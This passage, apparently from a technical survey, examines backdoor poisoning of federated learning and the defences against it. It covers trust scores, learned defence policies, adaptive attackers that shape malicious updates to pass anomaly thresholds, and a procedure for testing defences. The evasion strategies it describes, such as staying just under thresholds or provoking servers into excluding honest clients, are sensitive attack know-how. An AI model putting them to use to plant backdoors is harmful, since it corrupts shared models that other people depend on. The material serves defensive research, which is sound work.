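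Honest clients with unusual data have nonzero average scores. By the same approximation, an honest client that averages 0.6 sets off the alarm after about 19 appearances when $h = 4$, while an attacker who holds a score of 0.5 does not set it off. The server could compare each client with its own past scores, but a client that was malicious from the start would then set its own baseline and could shift it gradually.

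### How often a client comes back

The server gathers more evidence about a client only when it selects that client again. The table uses the two earlier set-ups from *BackFed*, then the upper end of the real deployments that Sun and colleagues described.

| Clients drawn per round | Average gap between appearances | Average time to six appearances | Chance of appearing at least twice in 500 rounds |
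|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 rounds | 60 rounds | Almost certain |
| 100 of 83,293 | 833 rounds | About 5,000 rounds | 12% |
| 1,000 of 10 million | 10,000 rounds | 60,000 rounds | 0.1% |

Client histories therefore suit a federation of hospitals or banks much better than one of phones. They also depend on clients being unable to escape a bad record by returning under a new identity.

In a very large federation, the server can keep one running total for the whole system, based on a value such as the number of flags in each round. This gives it a new observation every round, however many clients there are. But an alarm does not identify the attacker, so the server can respond only by treating every client more strictly.

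### AGSD: a trust score with a written rule

Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, present AGSD, which keeps a trust score for every client. The server typically needs only 50 images, and these can come from an unrelated dataset. In each round, it does the following:

1. It scales all updates to their median length and averages them into a provisional model.
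2. It sorts the clients into two groups, according to how their models differ from the provisional model and from the previous shared model.
3. It alters its images slightly so that the provisional model misclassifies them and tends to give them all the same label.
4. It runs each client's model on the altered images and calculates a trust index from the results.
5. It accepts the group with the higher average trust index, except for clients whose trust score is not above zero.

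Step 4 relies on two patterns that Ali and colleagues observed. Backdoored models gave the altered images fewer different labels than clean models did, because many images ended up in the attacker's target class. They were also more confident in those labels. If $\sigma_i$ measures how varied client $i$'s labels are and $\eta_i$ measures its confidence, the trust index is

$$\gamma_i = \text{softmax}_i(\sigma) - e^{-W}\,\text{softmax}_i(\eta)$$

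The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. $W$ is the gap between the largest and smallest shares for label variety, divided by the gap between the mean and smallest shares. Ali and colleagues intend $W$ to approach zero when all clients' labels are about equally varied, so that confidence counts for more. But in the published formula $W$ is always at least 1, because the largest share is never below the mean, so the factor $e^{-W}$ never exceeds 0.37.

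The server then updates the trust score, $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi_i + \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max} & \text{if the client's group is accepted} \\ \phi_i - (1 - \gamma_i/\gamma_{\max}) & \text{if it is rejected} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an honest client's trust index is 90% of the highest in the round. It gains 0.9 if the server accepts its group and loses 0.1 if the server rejects it, so an occasional mistaken rejection does little harm. A malicious client at 20% gains 0.2 if the server accepts its group and loses 0.8 if the server rejects it.

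Unlike the cumulative sum, this score lets clients store up credit. Ali and colleagues tested malicious clients that behaved honestly for the first 30 rounds. With 10 of 100 clients in each round, such a client takes part about three times and earns 0.9 each time, for a score of 2.7. Four rejections at 0.8 each would then bring the score below zero. The trust index fell as soon as the attack began, so the server could detect the malicious updates without relying on the score. An attacker who behaved honestly for 300 rounds could store 27 points, which would take 34 rejections to use up. Capping the score at 1 would reduce the number of rejections needed to two.

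The main tests were demanding because 45 of the 100 clients were malicious. If ten clients are drawn at random each round, at least half of them are malicious in about 50% of rounds, which violates the honest-majority assumption behind defences such as FLAME. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a model that recognises German traffic signs.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLAME | AGSD with 50 traffic-sign images | AGSD with 50 unrelated images |
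|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | 100% | 46% | 5% | 0% |
| Invisible trigger | 100% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Neurotoxin | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| IBA (limits how far the malicious model deviates) | 91% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

AGSD's main-task accuracy was 87% to 91%. The first two attacks succeeded less often against FLAME than the others did, but FLAME's accuracy in those two tests was only 51% and 42%.

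AGSD kept the attack success rate of the visible-trigger attack below 15% even when 85% of all clients were malicious. Ali and colleagues credit the trust scores, because some rounds in that setting contained only malicious clients, so neither group was safe to accept.

AGSD did much worse when clients' data differed strongly. In one test, 70% of the images in each class went to one group of clients. With unrelated images on the server, the ASR was 45% and accuracy was 54%. With traffic-sign images, the ASR was 2%, but accuracy was 9%, which made the model useless. Plain averaging reached 91% accuracy in the same test, although the backdoor worked almost every time.

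### A learned rule for changing trust

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) replaces the written rule with one learned through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action.

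For every client, the server measures the model's direction, its length relative to the median, and its effect on accuracy on a small validation set. It combines these with earlier evidence into an estimated probability that the client is malicious. The network then chooses to raise, lower or hold the client's trust, which sets its weight in the average. The paper gives this update, with its default settings:

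$$T_i \leftarrow T_i\,(1 - 0.3A_i + 0.2C_i)$$

$A_i$ is the client's anomaly score and $C_i$ measures how useful its contribution is. Trust stays constant when $A_i$ is two-thirds of $C_i$, so a client with a contribution score of 0.6 can keep an anomaly score of 0.4 indefinitely without losing trust. This tolerance works like the allowance $k$, except that a malicious client may be able to increase it by training well on the main task.

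The reward rises when validation accuracy rises or the server penalises malicious clients, and falls when the server penalises honest clients or the ASR rises. Of these, a real server can measure only validation accuracy. Measuring the others requires knowing the trigger or which clients are malicious, so training must happen in a simulation.

Palit's main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, with five participating in each round and a malicious share of 20%. The ROC-AUC in the table is the probability that the detector ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The values are averages over five runs.

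| Round | Main-task accuracy | ASR | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 1.1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42.0% | 20.4% | 0.63 |
| 30 | 56.8% | 26.1% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 62.3% | 42.9% | 0.50 |

Palit attributes the method's robustness to evidence that builds up over time. If evidence were building up, the ROC-AUC should rise, but it fell to chance level while the backdoor grew stronger. One possible reason is that the set-up assigns malicious clients in each round. If the assignments changed often, a client's history would have been little use for detection.

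Palit compared the deep Q-network with two other learned controllers and one that acted at random. In this comparison, all three had a lower ASR (27% to 36%) than the deep Q-network (41%), but their accuracy was only about 16%. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so it is unclear how much the deep Q-network reduced the ASR, if at all.

Palit presents the method as suitable for secure aggregation and tests it with fewer signals to simulate those conditions. Using direction alone raised the attack success rate from 42.8% to 47.0%. But even this version needs the direction of each client's model, which secure aggregation hides.

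### Training the server against simulated attackers

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the settings of simple defences. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the server commits to a policy first and the attacker then chooses the best reply. The server therefore learns a policy that should still work after the attacker has adjusted to it.

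The policy observes the last two hidden layers of the shared model. In every round it chooses three numbers:

- **A length limit:** the server scales updates to this length.
- **A trimming share:** the server drops this share of extreme values for each weight before averaging.
- **A setting for cleaning the finished model:** this controls either how far the server limits the activity of individual neurons or how many neurons it removes.

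*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that also tuned the similarity threshold in FoolsGold and the amount of random noise. The method therefore learns when to move several thresholds at once, which would be difficult to do by hand.

Training takes place before the real federation starts:

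1. The server builds a simulated federation of ten clients. Generative models supply the training data, starting from a small set of real examples (100 or 200 in the main set-up).
2. It draws ten attacks from a list.
3. For each attack, it adjusts the policy for a few steps. If the attacker can learn, it then trains the attacker to beat the adjusted policy.
4. It moves the general policy towards one that needs only a few adjustments to handle any attack on the list.

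The server repeats steps 2 to 4 for 100 iterations. In the real federation, it keeps adjusting the policy for the first 50 rounds on handwritten digits or the first 100 on CIFAR-10. The reward depends on how well the cleaned model performs on ordinary inputs and on inputs with a trigger.

A real server does not know the trigger, so it estimates the reward from generated data and simulated triggers. It can improve this estimate by trying to reconstruct the real trigger and clients' training images from the information it receives. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but clients who joined to keep their data private might still object.

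The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for a version trained only against fixed attacks. Of the 100 clients, five planted the simple backdoor and 20 took part in the split-trigger attack DBA. In the last two rows, other malicious clients also tried to ruin the model's accuracy.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping and median | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
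| Simple backdoor | 100% | 53.4% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| DBA | 78.2% | 62.6% | 99.5% | 28.4% |
| Simple backdoor plus accuracy attack | 82.2% | 57.8% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| DBA plus accuracy attack | 18.2% | 63.4% | 84.2% | 21.4% |

The clearest gain is against DBA. For the simple backdoor, the advantage over FLTrust with neuron clipping means little, because the measured ASR was about 10% even without an attack. Plain averaging has a low ASR in the last row because the model was ruined, with a main-task accuracy of 11%.

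Even with a fixed length limit that Li and colleagues tuned by hand, clipping and median reached only 53% accuracy without an attack, compared with 71% for plain averaging. This supports changing the limit during training. However, the policy also trims extreme values and cleans the finished model, so the result does not show how much changing the limit contributed.

FedGame, a defence from 2023, also treats attack and defence as a game, but it changes clients' weights directly. In every round, the server reconstructs a likely trigger from a combined model and adds it to clean examples. It then gives less weight to clients whose models assign those examples to the suspected target class. The attacker decides how much data to poison: poisoning more strengthens the backdoor but tends to lower the malicious clients' weights. If the server cannot reconstruct the trigger, those clients may keep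 high weights.

### Attackers unlike those in training

Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, distinguish uncertain attacks from unknown ones. An attack is uncertain if the server trained against it but does not know whether it is present, and unknown if it was absent from training. All the results in the table above concern uncertain attacks or mixtures of them, so they do not show whether the policy works against unknown attacks.

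Li and colleagues also tested unknown attacks, with mixed results.

| What the policy trained against | New element in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | An attacker that learns to damage accuracy | Slow adaptation on digits, failure on CIFAR-10 |
| Attackers that learn | A fixed attack on accuracy | Slightly worse than a policy that had trained against it |
| Attackers that learn | Simple backdoor and DBA, on digits | ASR of 0.9% and 22.6% |
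| Learned backdoor attacks with generated triggers | The attacker's actual trigger | ASR of nearly 50% |

Training against attackers that learn also helped against simpler attacks, but training against fixed attacks did not prepare the policy for an attacker that learns. This supports the method. The DBA result is weaker evidence, because the training had already used the pieces of the trigger, and because CRFL, an older defence that clips the shared model's weights and adds noise to them, had a slightly lower ASR of 21.5%.

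The most realistic test for a backdoor is one where the server does not know the trigger. The policy did poorly in this test even though the server knew the target class, probably because the reward was estimated using simulated triggers. If these do not resemble the real trigger, the estimated reward can stay high while the real backdoor succeeds, which gives no signal to change the policy. Reconstructing the trigger during training reduced the ASR, which fits this explanation. When the server knew the trigger but not the target class, the results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong class.

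Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a policy's performance can change when it faces a new attack instead of those in training. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the new attack and the training attacks, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two probability distributions differ. If the new attack never sends exactly the same update as any training attack, the distance is 1, even if the updates are very similar. The bound is then at least as large as the full range of possible rewards, so it gives no guarantee about performance against the new attack.

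Palit reports results for only one kind of backdoor, with a fixed trigger, so there is no evidence on whether that policy works against other attacks.

AGSD has no learned policy, but its rule relies on backdoored models giving the altered images similar labels with high confidence. Ali and colleagues tried several attacks that challenge this assumption or the sorting into groups. One used several triggers to make the labels more varied, and another lowered the model's confidence. A third kept the malicious model close to an honest one and reached an ASR of 100% against FLAME but at most 1% against AGSD.

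The highest attack success rate against AGSD in these tests was 15%, for the attack with several triggers. That attack was already weak, never exceeding 28% under plain averaging. Another attack trained the malicious model to resist the image alterations. Its failure against AGSD is weak evidence that the defence works, because it reached only 20% with no defence and ruined the model's accuracy. An attack that combined varied labels, low confidence and closeness to honest models would be a harder test.

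### Reacting too late

Every reactive defence lets some of the attack through while evidence accumulates. With 10 of 100 clients selected per round, the malicious client in the cumulative-sum example stays in training for about 60 rounds before the alarm. Li and colleagues' policy is still being adjusted to the real federation during the first tenth of training. Backdoors inserted in the last few rounds tend to last longest, and the server may have no time to respond to an attack that begins then.

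The server should therefore always limit the length of updates, so that no single update can replace the model before an alarm. It should also save earlier copies of the model. The last time a client's cumulative sum was zero is a reasonable estimate of when its attack began, so the server can use it to decide which copy to restore. In the example, that was just before the client first appeared in the table.

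Going back 60 rounds also discards 60 rounds of honest training. If the attacker's influence was small, repairing the current model may take less work than repeating those rounds. For attacks near the end of training, the operator can delay release until the server has checked the final model for a trigger.

### Swinging between strict and lenient

A server that relaxes its threshold as soon as an attack stops lets the attacker succeed again. Suppose a malicious update passes whenever the threshold is lenient, and the server detects the damage each time and tightens the threshold for the next ten rounds. An attacker who sends one in the first round and another each time the threshold relaxes gets 46 malicious updates through in 500 rounds.

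If the server instead doubles the strict period after each new attack, from 10 rounds to 20, 40 and so on, the attacker gets through only six times. However, the server rejects more updates from honest clients during strict periods, and a series of false alarms would lengthen those periods too. The operator should cap the doubling and shorten the strict period again after a long time without signs of an attack.

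Noise in the scores can make the threshold swing even without an attacker. Palit smooths the estimates of whether each client is malicious and reports that this stops them from oscillating, but gives no comparison without smoothing. Requiring stronger evidence to tighten the threshold than to keep it tight also helps, because small changes in the evidence around one value then do not switch the threshold back and forth.

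One AGSD run shows why it helps for trust scores to change slowly. Around round 80, malicious clients briefly had a higher trust index than honest ones, so the server chose the wrong group. But the malicious clients' trust scores were still negative from earlier rounds, which kept their updates, and the backdoor, out of the model. Honest updates were also left out because they were in the rejected group, so the server lost some training progress.

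### Provoking the server

An attacker may want the server to lower its cut-off after detecting an attack, because this can exclude honest clients. In the earlier example with ten clients, a cut-off of 3.5 scaled MADs already caught both malicious updates. Lowering it to 2 in response would only exclude the honest client with unusual data.

Tightening the threshold after an attack can help a second group of malicious clients that stays hidden. Suppose a round has 16 honest clients, two malicious clients that send conspicuous updates and two that send subtle ones. The server rejects the conspicuous updates, so the subtle ones make up 2 of the 18 it accepts, or 11%. If it responds to the attack by tightening the threshold and wrongly rejects six honest updates, the subtle updates' share rises by half, to 2 of 12, or 17%, even though the server accepted none of the conspicuous ones.

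The attacks tested against AGSD, the deep Q-network and the meta-Stackelberg policy are designed to plant a backdoor or damage accuracy. None is designed to provoke the server into excluding honest clients, so the results do not show how well these defences would resist such an attack.

The simplest protection is to keep the general threshold unchanged when it has already caught the suspicious updates. The server can lower its trust in the clients that sent them. It can then tighten the threshold for everyone only if the combined model shows signs of a backdoor. The small penalty AGSD gives honest clients in a rejected group also helps, since an attacker would have to cause many wrong rejections to exclude them for long.

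An attacker could still plant an obvious backdoor to make the server tighten the threshold. The operator can limit the harm by never tightening it so far that the false positive rate for a group of trusted clients exceeds a set maximum, such as 5% of their updates. The trusted group has to include clients with unusual data, because a stricter threshold would exclude them first.

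## Testing against an attacker who knows the threshold

Most of the attacks described so far were designed without a particular defence in mind. A malicious client that knows how the server scores updates can look for an update that stays within the threshold and still plants a backdoor. Before relying on a threshold, an operator needs to know how much harm such an update could do.

### The most harmful update that passes

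Let $s(\Delta)$ be the anomaly score of an update $\Delta$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. Let $B(\Delta)$ be the update's effect on the backdoor if the server accepts it, measured for example by the resulting attack success rate (ASR). The best the attacker can do is

$$B^*(\tau) = \max_{\Delta}\; B(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(\Delta)\le\tau$$

The threshold limits the score $s$, but the harm depends on $B$, so the threshold limits the harm only if every effective malicious update has a high score. A high true positive rate on known attacks does not show this, because an attacker can keep using any kind of update that passes.

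Lowering a fixed threshold never increases $B^*$, because fewer updates pass. But it may barely reduce $B^*$ until the server is rejecting most honest updates too. For example, a limit on an update's length allows an update of that length in any direction, including towards the backdoor.

Malicious updates that pass a defence gain the most weight when the defence keeps few updates. If four of 20 clients are malicious and all four are among the six that Multi-Metrics keeps, their share of the average rises from 20% to 67%. Krum selects only one update, so if that update is malicious, it has all the weight.

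A test of a current-round threshold has to include the malicious updates when computing it. In the earlier example, four malicious clients passed only because their own scores had raised the threshold. A test that computed the threshold from honest updates alone would have counted all four as caught.

### What the attacker may know

Researchers use "adaptive attacker" for people with very different amounts of information.

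| What the attacker knows | What the attacker still has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Whether the server uses a threshold at all |
| The kind of score | The settings and the current threshold |
| The score and all its settings | Honest updates, and any threshold that depends on them |
| The settings and every honest update in the round | Only the server's random choices |

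*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) tested an attacker who knows the detection method and its settings. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows the code running on the server. Both attackers belong in the third row, and the attacker in the tests by Fenaux and colleagues belongs in the fourth.

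An attacker in the third row can train an honest model and score it to estimate what the server will accept. The estimate is good only if clients hold similar data. Suppose the threshold varies between rounds, following a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An update that scores 3.0 passes half the time, and one that scores 2.4 passes about 98% of the time. To pass reliably, this attacker must therefore aim about a fifth below the mean threshold, which helps the server but won't make a dangerous threshold safe.

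An attacker can also use the shared model that the server sends back to check whether an attack got through. The attacker knows the trigger and can measure the ASR of each new model, which the server cannot do. Rejections may be even easier to notice in BaFFLe, because the server discards the whole round and keeps the previous model. A client that receives the same weights twice can infer that the server rejected the round. Andreina and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses this information.

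Such feedback is less useful in a large federation, where each malicious update has a small effect and a client may wait thousands of rounds before it receives the model again.

### Seven defences against full information

Fenaux and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and designed a separate attack for each defence. They looked for the smallest number of malicious clients, up to eight, that could break each defence. They averaged the results over three runs.

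| Defence | Fewest malicious clients | ASR | Main-task accuracy | ASR with 8 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 99.99% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.8% | 99.98% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | 99.98% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 99.97% |
| Clipped super-fine-tuning | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 98.7% |
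| No defence | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 99.99% |

Median of means divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages for each weight. The repeated version does this ten times and averages the results. Clipped super-fine-tuning, the researchers' own defence for removing backdoors, retrains the shared model on a small clean dataset after aggregation.

A single malicious client was enough to break three of the defences, just as it was with no defence. The norm-clipping result seems to conflict with that of Sun and colleagues, who used clipping successfully on handwritten digits against an attacker who knew the limit. The tasks and attacks differed, so both results may be right.

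Whether two malicious clients broke FLAME depends on the ASR cutoff for a successful attack. Fenaux and colleagues appear to use 50%, and the average ASR against FLAME was 55.6%. Krauß and Dmitrienko call an attack successful only above 60%. By that standard, FLAME would have withstood two malicious clients, though not eight.

The number of malicious clients needed also depends on the data. On the non-IID version of CIFAR-10, the attack needed four to break FLAME, two for Multi-Metrics and one for Krum. On handwritten digits, it needed eight, four and one. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the simpler task and smaller network made the backdoor harder to hide from FLAME. They do not explain why FLAME was also harder to break on non-IID CIFAR-10, where the greater variety among honest updates might be expected to help the attacker.

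The researchers designed attacks against six more defences but did not run them:

- **FoolsGold with Krum, and fine-tuning with pruning:** they argue that breaking one component already defeats each combination.
- **MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns:** they expect these detectors to fail because they rely on principles similar to those behind Krum and Multi-Metrics.

The paper's introduction says that the attacks break all 13 defences with at most four malicious clients, but the evidence covers only seven of those defences. MARS examines individual neurons, and AlignIns compares the signs of the largest weight changes, so passing their checks might weaken a backdoor more than passing Krum's does, though only an experiment can settle this.

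Real attackers usually have far less than full information. Clients receive the shared model but don't see one another's updates, so an attacker would have to intercept those updates or compromise the server, then wait for every honest client to finish before sending anything. Fenaux and colleagues chose this worst case deliberately, following the practice in cryptography. A defence that survives every possible attack by such an adversary will also survive weaker adversaries, but one that fails may still stop a real attacker, who might need more malicious clients than the table lists.

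The norm clipping result is the most relevant to real systems because the attacker needs to know the length limit but not the honest updates. The attacks on Krum, Multi-Metrics and FLAME use the honest updates directly, so their results are more likely to overstate what an ordinary malicious client could do.

Fenaux and colleagues respond to these failures by adding a removal defence after the filter. Other researchers have tried to make the filter harder to pass.

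### Requiring several measures to look normal

MESAS, the defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko propose, uses six measures of how a client's model differs from the shared one:

- the Euclidean distance between the two models
- the cosine distance between them
- the number of weights that increased
- the variance of the weights
- the largest weight change
- the smallest weight change that is not zero

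The server calculates these measures for the whole model and for each layer. It then takes the median of each measure across clients and compares the values above it with those below. Three statistical tests check whether the two sides have the same average distance from the median, the same spread and the same distribution. The server also looks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

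If a test finds a significant difference, the server splits the clients into two groups on that measure and rejects the smaller group. It then repeats the process with the remaining clients until no test finds a difference. The limits therefore depend on the current round, but someone still has to choose the significance level.

Running so many tests can cause false alarms. If six measures each go through three tests, and all 18 tests are independent with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one alarm would occur in about 17% of honest rounds. The tests are less independent when the measures are related, but testing every layer adds many more chances for an alarm. Honest scores also may not be symmetric around the median, particularly with non-IID data. Krauß and Dmitrienko say that MESAS does not slow training when there is no attack, but an operator should check how many honest updates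 it rejects.

Their main tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The shared model had already trained for 50 rounds with only honest clients, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after one round with malicious clients.

| Attack or setting | No defence | FoolsGold | FLAME | FLTrust | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 43% | 2% | 79% | 23% | 2% |
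| Last layer resembles an honest one | 64% | 64% | 89% | 46% | 2% |
| Update length resembles honest ones | 84% | 2% | 85% | 75% | 2% |
| Ordinary poisoning, very different client data | 77% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 2% |

FoolsGold examined only the last layer in these tests. It stopped the ordinary attack but had no effect when the malicious clients' last layers resembled those of honest clients.

FLAME made the ordinary attack more successful than it was with no defence, possibly because it accepted a mostly malicious group of clients. A simpler clustering method in the same tests appears to have done this. Its reported error rates match those of a server that accepted all nine malicious clients and two honest ones. Those 11 clients are a majority of the 20, so they would also satisfy FLAME's majority rule.

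Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried to evade MESAS themselves. They managed to make malicious updates look normal in length, direction, and largest and smallest change, but MESAS then detected the updates by their variance and number of increased weights. In a few experiments they also matched the variance, but main-task accuracy fell sharply, and they never matched all six measures.

This test is more serious than running old attacks against a new defence, but it shows only that one way of searching for such an update failed. In later work, Krauß, König and colleagues report that their method, AutoAdapt, can satisfy several defensive measures at once. Fenaux and colleagues expect that an attacker with full information could beat MESAS, but they did not test this because the MESAS code was not public.

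Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested MESAS against nine types of attack, six that plant backdoors and three that damage accuracy. They conclude that it resists all nine from an adaptive attacker, but they did not adapt the attacks to the defence in this comparison. The results show that MESAS can detect different kinds of attack, but give little evidence about whether it can detect them when the attacker knows the defence.

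One of those tests also shows why the ASR is not enough to judge a defense. In an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, MESAS kept the ASR to 3.7%. The paper reports a "false negative rate" of 81% for this test, but its explanation indicates that MESAS was rejecting honest updates. With 11 honest clients, MESAS would have rejected nine of their updates and trained on two. A reader comparing error rates between papers has to check which updates each paper calls positive.

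### Checking the model on data the attacker cannot see

BaFFLe tests the combined model rather than individual updates, so it can work with secure aggregation. The server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, who test it on their own data. An attacker can make a model behave normally on data they hold, but they do not know what data the other clients hold.

Each of the ten clients does the following:

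1. It measures the model's errors separately for each class. For birds, for example, it counts both birds that the model labels as something else and other images that it labels as birds.
2. It compares these errors with those of the last accepted model.
3. It checks whether the change is unusual compared with the changes between earlier accepted models.
4. It votes to accept or reject the new model.

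For step 3, the client uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. The threshold is the average outlier factor of several recently accepted models, so it changes during training. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and goes back to the previous one. Andreina and colleagues used a history of 20 accepted models and usually required five votes to reject a new one.

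Voting reduced false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a server that made the decision alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. Ten clients voting without the server rejected 2% to 3%, and the server and clients together rejected 3% to 4%. A false positive does more harm here than when a detector removes one client, because the round loses every honest client's contribution.

The adaptive attacker knew the detection method, the length of the history and the number of votes required, and sent only updates that passed the check on its own data. The backdoor made the classifier label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The table gives the share of these attacks that BaFFLe missed for three splits of the data between the clients and the server.

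| Data held by clients and server | Clients alone | Server alone | Clients and server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 95% and 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% and 1% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

The results support using data that the attacker cannot see, but the number of attacks was probably small. Every miss rate is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests about nine attacks in each cell. Catching all nine is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 28%. Combining the three data splits would give 27 caught out of 27, which is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 11%.

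The validating clients may also be malicious. Andreina and colleagues found that, in the worst case, half of the honest clients misjudged an adaptive attack. They calculated that a group of ten can then tolerate three malicious clients, fewer than a simple majority rule would suggest. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random draw of ten exceeds that limit in about 11% of rounds. Malicious clients could vote to accept a backdoored model, or vote against clean ones to slow training.

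The test used a semantic backdoor introduced through model replacement, which causes a sudden change that BaFFLe is designed to detect. Private data does not help against a backdoor that barely changes the errors on ordinary images, which may be true of one with an artificial trigger. Andreina and colleagues suggest that other kinds of backdoor would need different checks, which their voting system could use.

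### Flagging updates that are too regular

In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma and colleagues propose FeRA, a defence designed to detect malicious models whose internal responses vary too little. It could catch an attacker who has made an update look close to average on the usual measures. The server runs 64 examples through every client's model and applies two filters.

The consistency filter flags a client that meets three conditions in the same round: the changes in its model's responses vary less than the median, its weights are less aligned with the shared model than the median, and its similarity to its closest neighbour is in the top 40%. Because these limits move with the clients' scores, some clients always meet each condition. If the three measures were independent, the filter would flag 10% of honest clients even without an attack ($0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4$).

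The second filter flags a client for unusually large variation if its score is more than six median absolute deviations (MADs) above the median. Obioma and colleagues do not apply the scaling factor of 1.4826, so the cut-off is about four scaled MADs.

The server multiplies flagged updates by 0.1 instead of rejecting them, so an honest client with unusual data can still contribute a little. The server also needs to limit the length of updates, because a very large malicious update could still have a strong effect after this reduction.

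Two attacks on CIFAR-10 show why FeRA needs both filters. Each result is the ASR.

| Attack | No defence | Consistency filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 95.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Anticipate | 93.7% | 95.5% | 1.8% |

The Anticipate attack accounts for how later honest updates will affect the backdoor. Its updates varied enough to pass the consistency filter but were large enough for the second filter to catch. An attacker who knows about both filters would look for updates between the two limits.

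Obioma and colleagues tested an attacker who made updates look normal in size and direction and introduced the backdoor gradually. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.9%, compared with about 1.3% for the ordinary version of the attack. On four other datasets, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.46%.

The low figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper does not give the adapted attack's ASR without a defence. Three of the four datasets contain handwritten characters. In separate tests on such datasets, other attacks reached ASRs of 4.3% to 15.3% against FeRA, far higher than the attack designed to evade it. The adaptations may have weakened the backdoor so much that its ASR would have been low even without a defence.

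The attacker also did not directly try to imitate the normal variation in honest models' responses, which FeRA was built to check. The Anticipate attack passed that check without being designed to. A stronger test would have the attacker match both normal variation and normal size, then measure how much of the backdoor survives.

The main results do not include true or false positive rates. A low ASR could therefore mean either that FeRA usually identifies malicious clients or that it reduces many updates, including honest ones. The experiments also capped the malicious share of each round at 40%, so they did not test rounds with a malicious majority, which random sampling can produce.

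### A test procedure

A useful test has to give the attacker a fair chance to find the most harmful update that passes. These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down what the attacker knows, how many clients are malicious and how the server chooses clients for each round. Test an attacker who knows all the settings, then one who also knows every honest update. The difference shows how much the defence depends on hiding those updates.
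2. Run the adapted attack without the defence. If it barely works there, a low ASR with the defence is weak evidence.
3. Let the attacker respond to every measure that the server uses, including the one that is supposed to make the defence new.
4. Recompute the threshold in every round from the updates that the real server would use, malicious ones included. Let the attacker adjust to the new threshold and to any information that the returned model gives away.
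5. Increase the number of malicious clients and report the ASR for each number. A single "broken" result hides how close the defence was to the chosen limit.
6. Repeat the test with different random draws of clients and data, and report the individual runs as well as the average.

When a detector catches every attack in a test, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of attacks. If each attack has the same independent chance of passing, the detector has to catch 59 in a row before an operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. Attacks in the same training run are not independent, because each one may change the model and the threshold for the next. Several complete runs are therefore more informative than one run with many attacks.

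An evaluation should report the attack success rate throughout training, since a backdoor that worked for part of the run can be missed if only the final value is reported. It should compare main-task accuracy under attack with the accuracy under the same defence when nobody attacks. It should also report the true positive rate separately for each attack, and a false positive rate that covers rounds with and without malicious clients.

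An evaluation should report these figures alongside the threshold's values over the run and the scores of honest and malicious updates. In this hypothetical example, two training runs use the same honest clients and random choices, but only one includes an attacker.

| Round | Threshold without an attacker | Threshold with an attacker | Ratio | ASR with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
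| 200 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 300 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2% |

The threshold falls in both runs and the attack success rate stays low, so without comparing the runs, the defence would seem to be working. But by round 400 the attacker has made the threshold 1.8 times as high as it should be, and the server can now accept a malicious update that it would have rejected. The operator should continue the test until this ratio stops rising, then have the attacker send malicious updates that go right up to the threshold.

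## Testing against attacks that change during training

An attacker who knows the threshold may still use the same method in every round. Real attackers can change what they do in three ways, each of which needs a separate test. They can use a type of attack that nobody considered when choosing the score and threshold. They can change an attack's strength, timing or trigger between rounds. A client that the server has excluded can also return with another method or identity.

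A defence can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A detector that judges each round separately keeps no history for an attacker to exploit, but it may miss a new type of attack. One that keeps a record of each client may notice a gradual change, but it can't match the client to its record if the client returns under a new name.

### A new type of attack

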